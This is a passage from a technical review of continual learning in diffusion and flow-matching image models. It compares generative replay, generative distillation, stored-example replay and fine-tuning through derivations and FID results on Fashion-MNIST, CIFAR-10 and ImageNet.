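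| Flow-matching method | Fashion-MNIST: FID | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet, 100 classes: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Replay, equal share for each task | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Replay, tuned share | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |

For the last row, Palma and colleagues tried several weights at every task and kept the one with the best FID on validation images. On the two smaller datasets, the chosen weights gave replay less than an equal share. They take this to mean that the generated images were too poor to deserve full weight. Replay can beat fine-tuning, but tuning it this way requires real validation images from the old tasks and a full training run for each candidate weight.

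In a simpler test, Palma and colleagues trained a model on five separate clusters of points in the plane, one after another. Fine-tuning kept only the last cluster, while replay kept all five but in uneven proportions. Replay's error also grew as tasks accumulated.

### Why outlines survive while detail goes

Masip and colleagues noticed that replay damaged some parts of an image more than others. After several tasks, a T-shirt kept its silhouette but lost its finer detail, and a cat became extremely blurry. The images evidently kept some recognisable features, because a classifier that learned old classes from them still reached 50% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, even with two teacher steps. A classifier trained on each task in turn, without replay, reached 17%, and one trained on real images from all tasks reached 92%.

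The Gaussian example suggests why. If the pixel's mean is not 0, two-step sampling preserves the mean exactly and shrinks only the variation around it, so whatever all T-shirts have in common is preserved. Broad variation also outlasts fine variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another has 0.3, both fall to under a third of their original size in the first round, but after three rounds the broad feature retains 5.6% and the fine one 0.015%. At 45 degrees, the noise mostly hides fine variation, so the teacher's last estimate averages it away. In photographs, large shapes and overall brightness vary far more than texture does.

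The effect of training on a blurred image depends on the noise level. Under heavy noise, a blurred T-shirt and a sharp one look almost the same, so training on the blurred one still teaches the student roughly the right prediction. The sampler lays out the image at these noise levels, so the student keeps much of its ability to place a T-shirt. Under light noise, the two look different, and the student learns to turn a noisy smooth patch into a clean smooth patch. It therefore loses the ability to add the T-shirt's detail. Masip and colleagues likewise concluded that replay mainly damages a model's denoising ability, the part that adds detail.

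### Which noise levels fine-tuning forgets

Fine-tuning, by contrast, does its damage at high noise levels. *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models* (Zając, Deja and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tracked a model's loss on its first task while the model learned four more. On a scale of 1,000 noise levels, the loss hardly changed at level 50, where there is little noise, but rose substantially at level 700. Training on images of coats apparently maintains a model's ability to remove light noise from images of shirts, but not its ability to form a shirt out of heavy noise.

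Zając and colleagues had more success with generative replay than Masip and colleagues did later. On Fashion-MNIST, generative replay in the earlier study reached an average FID per task of 31.6, compared with 107.5 for fine-tuning. According to Masip and colleagues, that study used the slow DDPM sampler, which limited it to a fixed set of generated images. Its network also received the task's identity as input. Better samples and task labels could both have helped, but no experiment separates their effects.

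Stored examples worked better still, but only when given less weight than new data. With 200 real images per task and equal weight on old and new data, the average FID was 31.3, about the same as for generative replay. The model had overfitted the stored images at low noise. At noise level 50, its loss fell on those images but rose on unseen images of the same classes. There was no sign of overfitting at level 700, perhaps because heavy noise makes every repetition of an image look different. Cutting the weight on the stored images to 0.01 improved the FID to 18.3.

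These experiments also showed that bits per dimension is a misleading metric. It measures how well a model predicts unseen images, as the number of bits needed per pixel value (lower is better). On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning averaged 3.62 bits and equal-weight experience replay 4.04, so fine-tuning scored better even though its model could no longer generate the old classes. For a diffusion model, bits per dimension is a weighted sum of the errors at all noise levels, and most of the sum comes from levels with little noise. Fine-tuning does little harm at these levels, whereas overfitting to stored images does a lot. The levels with heavy noise determine whether a shirt appears at all, but they barely affect the total.

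### How this differs from model collapse

The decay seen with replay resembles model collapse, in which generative models gradually degrade when trained repeatedly on generated data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe common patterns taking over while rare ones disappear. *GUIDE* (2024) used plain generative replay to train a diffusion model that supplied images to a classifier. It similarly reports that forgetting showed up as less diverse images, and links this to a shortage of samples from rare regions of the data.

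Theoretical work on model collapse usually assumes that each training round mixes generated data with a share $\alpha$ of fresh real data. Under this assumption, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that the generated distribution drifts even with a perfect network if the sampler stops slightly before the noise reaches zero, as samplers commonly do. It converges to a fixed mixture of increasingly smoothed copies of the real distribution, which loses more fine structure than coarse. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this mixture becomes pure noise, whereas the DDIM example ends in a single value, because the two samplers make different errors. When they retrained a model on CIFAR-10 for eight rounds, its images lost fine detail, fastest when $\alpha$ was small. They attribute this loss to smoothing by the learned sampler, since stopping early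 would have made the images grainier.

Fresh data also makes old errors fade. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan find that, when each round's errors are small, an error made $m$ rounds ago is weighted by about $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of fresh data. If half the data is fresh, an error from four rounds ago has about 0.4% of its original weight.

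Continual learning lacks this correction. The new real images show coats and bags, not the shirts of the first task. For shirts, $\alpha$ is zero and the factor stays at 1, however much new data comes in. Training on the new task can also overwrite what the model knows about shirts, which does not happen in model collapse, where every round has the same target. Xie and Hu attribute forgetting to interference between tasks and collapse to training a model on its own output. A diffusion model trained with generative replay is exposed to both. The standard protection against collapse is to keep real data in every round, but for old tasks that means storing examples, which generative replay was supposed to make unnecessary.

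## Copying the teacher at every noise level

Masip and colleagues first described generative distillation in 2023 and published it in a conference volume in 2025. The method trains the student to match the teacher's noise predictions, which contain none of the sampler's errors. The teacher generates images of earlier tasks, as in generative replay, but the method uses them only to make noisy inputs.

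### One training step

A training step on task $i$ begins as in generative replay, with equal numbers of real new images and images from the teacher. The program mixes each image with fresh noise at its own random level, which gives noisy real images $x_t$ and noisy generated ones $\tilde{x}_s$. The student then predicts the noise in all of them, and the teacher predicts it in the generated ones. The update changes the student's weights to reduce

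$$L = \frac{1}{i}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{i}\Big)\lambda\,\lVert \varepsilon_{T}(\tilde{x}_s,s)-\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_s,s)\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise drawn for the real image, $\varepsilon_T$ is the teacher and $\lambda$ is a constant that balances the two terms. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss on new data. The second compares the student's prediction for a generated image with the teacher's, whereas generative replay would compare it with the noise actually drawn for that image. Generative distillation uses that noise only to build the input. The program generates new images for each step and discards them afterwards.

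The dataset of one-pixel images with values +1 and −1 shows why the teacher's prediction is a better target. When the noisy pixel is 0, replay gives the student a target of −1 half the time and +1 the other half, and the student must average them over many training steps. The teacher has already done this averaging, so its prediction is 0 every time. Soft labels help a classifier in a similar way, by replacing a single answer with a summary of all the plausible ones.

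At the start of a task, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, so the distillation term is zero. Its gradient is proportional to the difference between the two models' predictions, so it is also zero, and the first update comes entirely from the new task. As training on coats and bags changes the weights, the student's predictions on noisy shirts begin to differ from the teacher's. The distillation term then pulls them back toward the teacher's, more strongly as the difference grows.

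Generative replay has no such resting point. If the sampler blurs shirts, the average noise in the blurred shirts differs from what the teacher predicts, so the replay term starts changing the student immediately. The student would drift towards blurred shirts even if the new data had no effect on it.

### What the student converges to

Masip and colleagues use an unconditional model (one without class or task labels), so the model makes a single prediction for a noisy image that could be either a shirt or a coat, and that prediction has to work for both tasks.

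As in the formula for replay, $p_t$ and $\tilde{p}_t$ are the densities of noisy new images and noisy teacher images, and $m$ is the average noise in the new ones. If the student predicts $c$ at $x$, its expected loss there is a constant plus

$$\frac{1}{i}\,p_t(x)\,\lVert m(x,t)-c\rVert^2+\Big(1-\frac{1}{i}\Big)\lambda\,\tilde{p}_t(x)\,\lVert \varepsilon_T(x,t)-c\rVert^2$$

The constant is the part of the ordinary loss that no prediction can reduce. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best prediction:

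$$\varepsilon^*(x,t)=\frac{\frac{1}{i}\,p_t(x)\,m(x,t)+\big(1-\frac{1}{i}\big)\lambda\,\tilde{p}_t(x)\,\varepsilon_T(x,t)}{\frac{1}{i}\,p_t(x)+\big(1-\frac{1}{i}\big)\lambda\,\tilde{p}_t(x)}$$

This is an average of the new task's noise prediction and the teacher's, each weighted by how likely its images are to look like $x$. Under light noise, a shirt still looks like a shirt, so $p_t(x)$ is close to zero and the student should repeat the teacher's prediction. Under heavy noise, shirts and coats look alike, so the student should blend the two predictions. An unconditional model needs that blend because it could still generate either garment at the start of sampling. If the network also received class labels, old and new classes would never share an input, and the student could in principle match both targets exactly.

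Palma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for flow matching. The density-weighted average is the only minimiser, and a sampler that follows it from pure noise generates old and new images in the proportions set by the weights.

The formula for generative replay had the same form, but with the average noise in the teacher's samples, which depends on the sampler, in place of $\varepsilon_T$. Although $\varepsilon_T$ does not depend on the sampler, the sampler still affects the result through $\tilde{p}_t$, which determines how much weight the teacher's prediction gets at each point.

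Under ideal conditions, generative distillation is equivalent to joint training. Suppose the teacher has learned its data perfectly, its samples are faithful and $\lambda$ is 1. Then $\tilde{p}_t$ is the density of noisy real images from earlier tasks, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the average noise in them. The formula then gives the average noise in a pool where new images make up $1/i$ of the total and old images the rest, which is exactly what a network trained on that pool would learn. If the teacher's $i-1$ tasks had equal shares, every task now has a share of $1/i$, and the same argument applies to the next task. Generative replay has the same optimum under these conditions, so the two methods differ only when at least one condition fails.

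Masip and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.75, which shifts the mixture towards new data. The new task's share rises from $1/i$ to $1/(1+0.75(i-1))$, which is 57% instead of 50% for the second task and 25% instead of 20% for the fifth. With ideal networks and samplers, the five tasks would end up with shares of about 13%, 18%, 21%, 23% and 25%, from oldest to newest. The class-frequency divergence of that mixture is only 0.02. Real networks cannot match both targets everywhere, so $\lambda$ also influences how much of the remaining error falls on old images.

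### The one-pixel example completed

In the Gaussian example from the discussion of replay, each image was a single pixel with standard deviation 1, and a teacher that sampled in two steps produced images with standard deviation 0.5. At noise angle $\varphi$, the first teacher's noise prediction is $x\sin\varphi$, which is exactly right for the real data. At 45 degrees, this prediction is $0.71x$.

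A replay student fits the noise in the shrunken samples instead. At 45 degrees, the average noise in these samples is $1.13x$, so the student predicts more noise in each pixel and removes too much. Its estimate of the clean pixel falls from $0.71x$ to $0.28x$.

A distillation student trains on noisy versions of the same shrunken samples, but its target for each is $x\sin\varphi$. A student that matches this target has learned the function for data with standard deviation 1, and so will every later student. After four rounds, the learned standard deviation is still 1, even with two teacher steps, whereas the last replay teacher's samples had a standard deviation of 0.0015. Sampling the final model in two steps would still shrink the standard deviation of its images to 0.5, but this happens only once, and sampling the same model in 100 steps gives 0.99.

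Palma and colleagues point out that, in their own method, an error in the sampler changes the inputs on which the student is compared with the teacher, but doesn't make the teacher's predictions on those inputs any less valid. They add that if the sampler avoids some region, nothing keeps the student close to the teacher there. The example ignores this problem because it assumes a student that learns a perfect rule from any set of inputs. At an angle of 10 degrees, where the image is almost clean, about one real pixel in 22 lies more than 2 away from zero, compared with about one in 7,800 among pixels made from two-step samples, so a real network would get almost no practice on these unusual pixels.

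Training on the new task makes this worse. Suppose the new task's pixels centre on 4, also with standard deviation 1. A clean pixel of 2 is then equally likely to belong to either task, so joint training on both tasks gives each half the weight there. The teacher's two-step samples almost never reach 2, so with $\lambda$ at 1 the weight on its prediction there falls to 0.5% under very light noise, and the student treats an unusual old image as a new one. With ten teacher steps the weight would be 39%. Distillation should therefore stop blur from accumulating, but a poor sampler can still make the model lose some of its rarer old images.

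### Results on two small datasets

Masip and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two randomly chosen classes, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The network trained on each task for 9,400 updates with Fashion-MNIST and 31,400 with CIFAR-10. The teacher sampled in two steps on Fashion-MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, the fewest steps that had produced distinguishable objects in an earlier trial. After the last task, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with test images from all ten classes.

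They also trained a classifier alongside the diffusion model. For each new task, the classifier trained on real images of the new classes and generated images of the old ones, which its previous version had labelled. Its final accuracy indicates how useful the generated images are as training data.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Divergence | Classifier accuracy | CIFAR-10: FID | Divergence | Classifier accuracy |
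|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 2 teacher steps | 23.5 | 0.25 | 72% | 48.8 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Distillation, 10 teacher steps | 20.3 | 0.13 | 79% | 42.3 | 0.15 | 31% |
| Distillation, 100 teacher steps | 23.7 | 0.12 | 80% | 30.5 | 0.27 | 35% |
| Experience replay, 10 images | 56.2 | 0.72 | 60% | 62.0 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Experience replay, 100 images | 33.3 | 0.33 | 79% | 42.3 | 0.25 | 12% |
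| Experience replay, 1,000 images | 21.6 | 0.28 | 76% | 49.6 | 0.48 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.8 | 4.82 | 17% | 55.8 | 1.14 | 19% |
| Joint training | 15.5 | 0.08 | 92% | 31.9 | 0.12 | 77% |

With these standard numbers of teacher steps, replacing replay with distillation cut the FID from 211.8 to 23.5 on the first dataset and from 96.4 to 42.3 on the second. The divergence fell from 3.39 to 0.25 on the first and from 0.74 to 0.15 on the second. Shirts and cats from early tasks kept their detail, and the images looked similar to those from joint training.

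The strongest support for copying predictions comes from varying the number of teacher steps. On both datasets, distillation with two steps had a better FID than replay with 100 steps, which scored 57.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 66.5 on CIFAR-10. The two-step samples on CIFAR-10 contain no recognisable objects, so images that are useless as training data can evidently still be good inputs for copying the teacher's predictions. Masip and colleagues even got better FIDs than their standard replay by distilling on pure Gaussian noise.

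Better samples still helped, mostly by keeping the classes balanced. Going from two to ten teacher steps cut the divergence from 0.25 to 0.13 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.69 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, while the FID improved much less. This pattern is expected from the one-pixel example, where poor samples made the model forget some old images without blurring the rest.

The effect of going from 10 to 100 steps is less clear. On Fashion-MNIST it made almost no difference, which suggests that the sampler was no longer the main source of error. On CIFAR-10 the FID fell from 42.3 to 30.5, about the same as joint training, but the divergence rose from 0.15 to 0.27. This suggests better images with a less even mix of classes, although three seeds are too few to be confident about either change. Masip and colleagues, who discuss mainly the Fashion-MNIST images, concluded that 100 steps brought no significant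 benefit over 10.

Classifier accuracy is much less favourable on CIFAR-10. At the standard setting it was 31%, compared with 26% for replay and 77% for a classifier trained on real images of all classes. Fine-tuning reached 19%, close to the 20% that a classifier could get by recognising only the last two classes. Masip and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the dataset's difficulty and the small number of sampling steps.

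Forgetting in the diffusion model cannot explain the whole gap. With 100 teacher steps, the model's FID matched that of joint training, yet the classifier reached only 35%. Part of the problem may be that even jointly trained models of this size make poor training images. The labels are another possible cause, because each classifier learns the old classes from its predecessor's guesses. A classifier trained the same way on images from the jointly trained diffusion model would help separate these causes, but the experiments did not include one.

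### Comparison with storing real images

The experience replay in the table stores a fixed total of real images, chosen at random and divided equally among the earlier tasks. With 100 stored images, each of the first four tasks has 25 when the fifth begins. On Fashion-MNIST, distillation performed about as well as storing 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, it matched the FID from storing 100 images and had a better divergence than any of the three buffers.

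Storing more images did not always help. On CIFAR-10, both FID and divergence were worse with 1,000 images than with 100, which surprised Masip and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that learned from these models also scored lower than fine-tuning.

The comparison probably understates what stored images can do. Masip and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for distillation but gave stored images the same weight as in generative replay, although Zając and colleagues had greatly improved experience replay by lowering the weight on stored images. The results therefore show that distillation can match a simple buffer of 100 to 1,000 images, but a tuned buffer might well do better.

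Saving storage is not a good reason to prefer distillation at this scale. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 3 megabytes uncompressed, compared with about 143 megabytes for the teacher's 35.7 million parameters at four bytes each. However, the teacher occupies this space only during training, while a buffer has to be kept between tasks. Distillation has a clearer advantage when privacy rules or licences forbid keeping the images.

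### Time and memory

Compared with replay, generative distillation needs one extra forward pass per training step, in which the teacher predicts the noise in the generated images. Masip and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of each method on an older graphics card, the GeForce 1080 Ti:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 2 teacher steps | CIFAR-10, 10 teacher steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.25 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
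| Generative replay | 0.66 seconds | 1.88 seconds |
| Generative distillation | 0.75 seconds | 1.99 seconds |

Distillation took 13% longer than replay on Fashion-MNIST and 6% longer on CIFAR-10. Both methods were much slower than fine-tuning, with distillation taking about three times as long on Fashion-MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10.

Most of the extra time on CIFAR-10 goes into generating images. Judging by the difference in time between distillation and replay, one teacher pass takes about 0.11 seconds, so the ten sampling steps take about 1.1 seconds. Training the student on the generated half of the batch takes roughly another 0.38 seconds, as much as training on the real half. At that rate, using 100 teacher steps would bring each training step to about 12 seconds, about 30 times as long as a fine-tuning step. The CIFAR-10 model that matched the FID of joint training was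 therefore very slow to train.

This overhead weakens the case for distillation as a way to save computation. If joint training makes a fixed number of passes over all the data so far, the computation needed for retraining grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so retraining for task 5 takes five times as much as fine-tuning on one task. Distillation on CIFAR-10 takes about 5.2 times as much for every task, so it needs less computation per task than joint retraining only from the sixth task. Over the experiment's five tasks, joint retraining would have needed less computation. Distillation with two steps on Fashion-MNIST matches the computation of joint retraining much earlier, at about the third task.

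Keeping the frozen teacher in memory doubles the number of parameters stored, from 35.7 to 71.5 million on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9 to 85.7 million on Fashion-MNIST. Total memory use less than doubles, because the teacher needs no gradients or optimiser state.

### Tuning, scale and tests by other groups

Masip and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying 13 values between 0.1 and 3 on Fashion-MNIST, training on the whole sequence of tasks each time and keeping the value with the best final FID. A real continual learner could not do this, because it goes through the sequence only once and has no access to later tasks. However, the chosen value also worked on CIFAR-10, where they did not tune it.

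The images were also small, and the training was short. Masip and colleagues expected the benefit to carry over to larger images but left that for others to test.

Palma and colleagues have since used generative distillation as a baseline for their own method. They reproduced it on their three-task ImageNet sequence, which Masip and colleagues had not tested, and list results for the two small datasets.

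| Final FID | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, diffusion | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
| Generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |

The figures for the small datasets may not be an independent check, because Palma and colleagues describe reproducing the method only for ImageNet. Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training on Fashion-MNIST, just over half on CIFAR-10 and little more than a third on ImageNet. The ImageNet model learned only two more tasks after its first and received class labels, which should both have made forgetting easier to avoid. But ImageNet's photographs are much more varied than the images in the other datasets, and the model worked on compressed versions of them, so the reason for the smaller benefit is unclear.

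Generative distillation did worse than fine-tuning on microscope images. Palma and colleagues trained a model on three batches of images of the same type of human cell, in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. Only the staining and imaging conditions differed between batches; the genes were the same. Fine-tuning causes less forgetting when tasks are this similar, because training on a new batch also rehearses most of what the model learned from the old ones. That would explain a small benefit from distillation, but not why it did worse. Plain replay with flow matching reached an FID of 22.2 on the three batches together, so generated images could be useful on this data.

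In related work on industrial sensors, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to supply old data to a classifier (*Continual Learning with Diffusion-based Generative Replay for Industrial Streaming Data*). Their method, Distillation-based Self-Guidance, also penalises the difference between the noise predictions of the old and new generators, but it compares them on noisy data from the new task rather than on generated samples of earlier tasks.

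He and colleagues tested it on vibrations from faulty bearings, body-sensor readings of daily activities and smartphone accelerometer data. Final accuracy was 99.7%, 96.0% and 65.7%, compared with 96.8%, 91.0% and 62.7% for a classifier that replayed stored data. Replay from a GAN gave 31.0%, 72.6% and 41.5%. It is hard to tell how much distillation helped, because they did not test a diffusion model without it. The improvement over the GAN might come entirely from the better type of generator.

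Their forgetting scores are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. They define forgetting as the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, and report 33.6 percentage points on the bearing data. But with a final average accuracy of 99.7% over five tasks, the average drop on the first four can be at most 0.4 points.

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) uses the same teacher and student arrangement as one part of a method for removing concepts from a text-to-image model one after another. At each removal, the student learns to match the frozen previous model's predictions for closely related concepts. The method also carefully chooses a replacement for the removed concept and penalizes weight changes. This combination kept the model stable over ten removals, while most of the other methods tested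 collapsed after three to five.

In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) use generative distillation as their replay baseline and add a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The combination retained earlier tasks better than replay alone, both in generating ImageNet photographs and controlling simulated robots. They argue that small mismatches between replayed and real data can accumulate and move the weights far from values that worked well for earlier tasks, even while the model still fits the replayed samples.

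## Where teacher and student are compared

Generative distillation compares the teacher and the student on one noisy input at a time, whereas users see only finished images. Agreement on individual inputs limits how far the student's images can drift from the teacher's, but only under conditions that the published experiments partly meet. The result depends heavily on which inputs the trainer chooses. Besides images from the teacher, Masip and colleagues tried pure noise and the new task's own images, neither of which requires the teacher to generate images.

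### From noise predictions to finished images

Suppose both models sample as DDPM does, adding a little fresh noise at every step. A run starts from pure noise $x_T$ and passes through $x_{T-1}$, $x_{T-2}$ and so on down to the image $x_0$. Let $Q_t(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ be the probability density of the teacher's step from level $t$, and $S_t(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ that of the student's. The density of a whole run is the density of its starting noise times the densities of all its steps. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so it cancels in the ratio:

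$$\ln\frac{Q(x_0,\dots,x_T)}{S(x_0,\dots,x_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{Q_t(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{S_t(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

The KL divergence between the two reverse processes is the average of the left side over the teacher's runs. On the right, averaging over the next state turns each term into the KL divergence between two single steps, which leaves an average over the current state:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_t(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\big\Vert\,S_t(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

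This is the chain rule for KL divergence. *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of distillation on this rule, for both diffusion models and ordinary language models.

In DDPM, both steps are Gaussians with the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. With $\beta_t = 1-a_t/a_{t-1}$, the mean of a step is

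$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\varepsilon(x_t,t)\right)$$

Teacher and student receive the same $x_t$, so their means differ only through their noise predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim Q}\lVert\varepsilon_T(x_t,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-\beta_t)(1-a_t)}$$

Ho and colleagues derived the same weight for ordinary training, where the noise actually drawn takes the place of the teacher's prediction.

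Two standard results carry this over to the finished images. Ignoring the intermediate states cannot increase a KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,S_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,S)}$$

where $Q_0$ and $S_0$ are the distributions of finished images. The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of images. If the KL divergence is 0.02, the bound is 0.1. A teacher whose images are 20% shirts then has a student whose images are between 10% and 30% shirts.

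However, the bound guarantees a small change only if the two noise predictions match almost perfectly. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels and tried two step variances, one of which was $\beta_t$. With that variance and CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the bound is about 0.12 if the predictions typically differ by 0.1% of the noise's standard deviation at every level. If they differ by 1%, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because total variation distance is never more than 1. The actual change may be far smaller than the bound.

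A student that has learned something new shouldn't match its teacher perfectly. If an unconditional model generates half shirts and half coats after its second task, its images are at a distance of 0.5 from those of a teacher that knew only shirts, even though it has forgotten nothing. The guarantee is more useful when the model receives a class label or a prompt, because it can then apply to each old label separately. Li and colleagues state it this way.

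### Where the guarantee stops

The chain rule averages over the states that the teacher passes through while sampling, whereas generative distillation uses finished images with fresh noise added. With a perfect network and very small steps, both give the same distribution at every noise level, but real samplers drift away from it, which researchers call exposure bias. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an error in one step gives the network a slightly wrong input for the next, which causes a further error. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) traces the drift to the network's prediction errors. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that the error grew with the number of steps even without randomness in the sampler, so random sampling is not the cause.

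The mismatch is easy to see with a crude sampler. In the one-pixel Gaussian example, noisy real pixels have a standard deviation of 1 at 45 degrees. A two-step teacher passes through states with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its finished samples have a standard deviation of 0.79 after noise is added again. A student that matches the teacher on one of these sets of inputs may not match it on another. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that, for the text diffusion model in their experiments, the student's individual predictions stay close to the teacher's on corrupted teacher outputs. They make no claim about the sampler's final output.

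The usual distillation loss also leaves out the weights $w_t$. With a step variance of $\beta_t$, the weight is 0.5 at level 1, 0.019 at level 50, 0.0055 at level 500 and 0.010 at level 1,000. The steps near the finished image add so little noise that even a tiny shift in their mean adds a lot to the KL divergence, whether or not a person could see the shift. Bits per dimension has the same bias. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights from ordinary training because this made better images. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 3.17 without the weights and 13.51 with them.

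Without the weights, the loss still bounds the KL divergence, but more loosely. No weight is much above one half, so with 1,000 levels the divergence is at most about 500 times the average unweighted loss, provided that the trainer measures this loss on the right states. If the difference between teacher and student is spread evenly over the levels, this bound is about 50 times the actual divergence.

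Deterministic sampling is a bigger obstacle. A DDIM step adds no noise, so from a given state the teacher always moves to a single point. If the student moves to any other point, however close, the KL divergence between the two steps is infinite. Likewise, $w_t$ in the formula grows without limit as $\sigma_t$ approaches zero. Li and colleagues state the chain rule only for finite divergences, which excludes this case. Masip and colleagues measured all their models with DDIM, so the KL argument does not cover their published results.

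For DDIM it makes more sense to ask how far apart two images are when both models start from the same noise. Let $d_t$ be the distance between their noisy images at level $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two networks' predictions on the teacher's noisy image. If the student's prediction changes by at most $L$ times as much as its input, then after a step down to level $s$

$$d_s\le\left(\sqrt{\frac{a_s}{a_t}}+bL\right)d_t+b\,\delta_t,\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{a_s(1-a_t)}{a_t}}-\sqrt{1-a_s}$$

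The distance starts at zero, and small disagreements between teacher and student lead to small differences in the image, although later steps can amplify them. However, $L$ is hard to calculate for a large network and may be large. The argument supports distillation with DDIM but gives no useful figure for how much a real model can forget. It still requires the student to match the teacher on the states that the teacher's sampler visits.

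### Coverage error and teacher error

A low distillation loss reveals nothing directly about inputs that the trainer never tested. Li and colleagues call the resulting term coverage error. They consider a model that receives prompts, of which the trainer keeps a few as anchors. Let $\Delta(c)$ be the total variation distance between the teacher's and the student's outputs for prompt $c$. Assign every old prompt to an anchor $a(c)$, and suppose that $\Delta$ changes by at most $L_\Delta$ for each unit of distance $d$ between prompts. Then

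$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\Delta(c)\le\mathbb{E}_c\,\Delta\big(a(c)\big)+L_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_c\,d\big(c,a(c)\big)$$

Training on a fixed set of anchors can reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which depends on which anchors are chosen. Adding anchors doesn't always help, because each one then gets less training for the same amount of computation. In one of Li and colleagues' language tests, 120 prompts per task worked worse than 64.

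The same reasoning applies to noisy images in an unconditional diffusion model. Suppose the student is compared with the teacher on a plain T-shirt that the teacher generated, but not on a striped one. If the same noise is added to both images, the distance between the noisy versions is $\sqrt{a_t}$ times the distance between the clean ones. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, that factor is about 0.08 at level 700 and 0.99 at level 50. One T-shirt can therefore substitute for many others under heavy noise, but under light noise the student needs inputs that look like the particular shirts it has to preserve, or it has to generalise from different ones.

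Random sampling error is a lesser concern. Li and colleagues bound it for a fixed student. With 10,000 independent runs of the teacher, there is a 95% probability that the measured average loss differs from the true average by at most 1.4% of the largest possible loss. The bound is harder to apply to a student trained on the same samples, because training fits the student to them. But generative distillation draws new images at every step, about 1.2 million per task in Masip and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST runs. Types of image that the teacher's sampler almost never produces are a more serious problem, and drawing more images from the same sampler hardly helps.

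Even with perfect coverage, the student learns the teacher's faults. Suppose 98% of real shirt photographs pass a quality test, but only 90% of the teacher's images do. If the student's images are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the teacher's, at least 85% of the student's pass. The student can therefore fall at most 5 percentage points below the teacher, but matching the teacher does not close the 8-point gap between the teacher and real photographs. Li and colleagues likewise note that the method cannot repair knowledge the teacher has already lost.

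### Distilling on noise or on the new task's images

Most of the extra time in generative distillation goes into making the teacher's images, so it would help to use inputs that are faster to produce. Masip and colleagues' simplest alternative gives both networks Gaussian noise at every noise level, even those where a real input would look almost clean. This amounts to having the teacher take zero sampling steps. Their other alternative follows *Learning without Forgetting* and reuses the noisy images of the new task. Judging by their timings, a CIFAR-10 training step would take roughly 0.9 seconds with noise and 0.5 seconds with the new task's images, compared with 2.0 seconds with the teacher's images.

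They tuned the distillation weight $\lambda$ separately for each kind of input on Fashion-MNIST. The best values were 8 for noise, 1.25 for the new task's images and 0.75 for the teacher's images. The table gives the results after five tasks, with the standard number of teacher steps (two on Fashion-MNIST, ten on CIFAR-10). The accuracy is for the classifier that learned old classes from the generated images.

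| Distillation input | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Divergence | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: FID | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 38.9 | 0.85 | 63% | 51.4 | 0.75 | 30% |
| New task's images | 65.0 | 0.37 | 35% | 62.1 | 0.49 | 23% |
| Teacher's images | 23.5 | 0.25 | 72% | 42.3 | 0.15 | 31% |
| No distillation (fine-tuning) | 68.8 | 4.82 | 17% | 55.8 | 1.14 | 19% |

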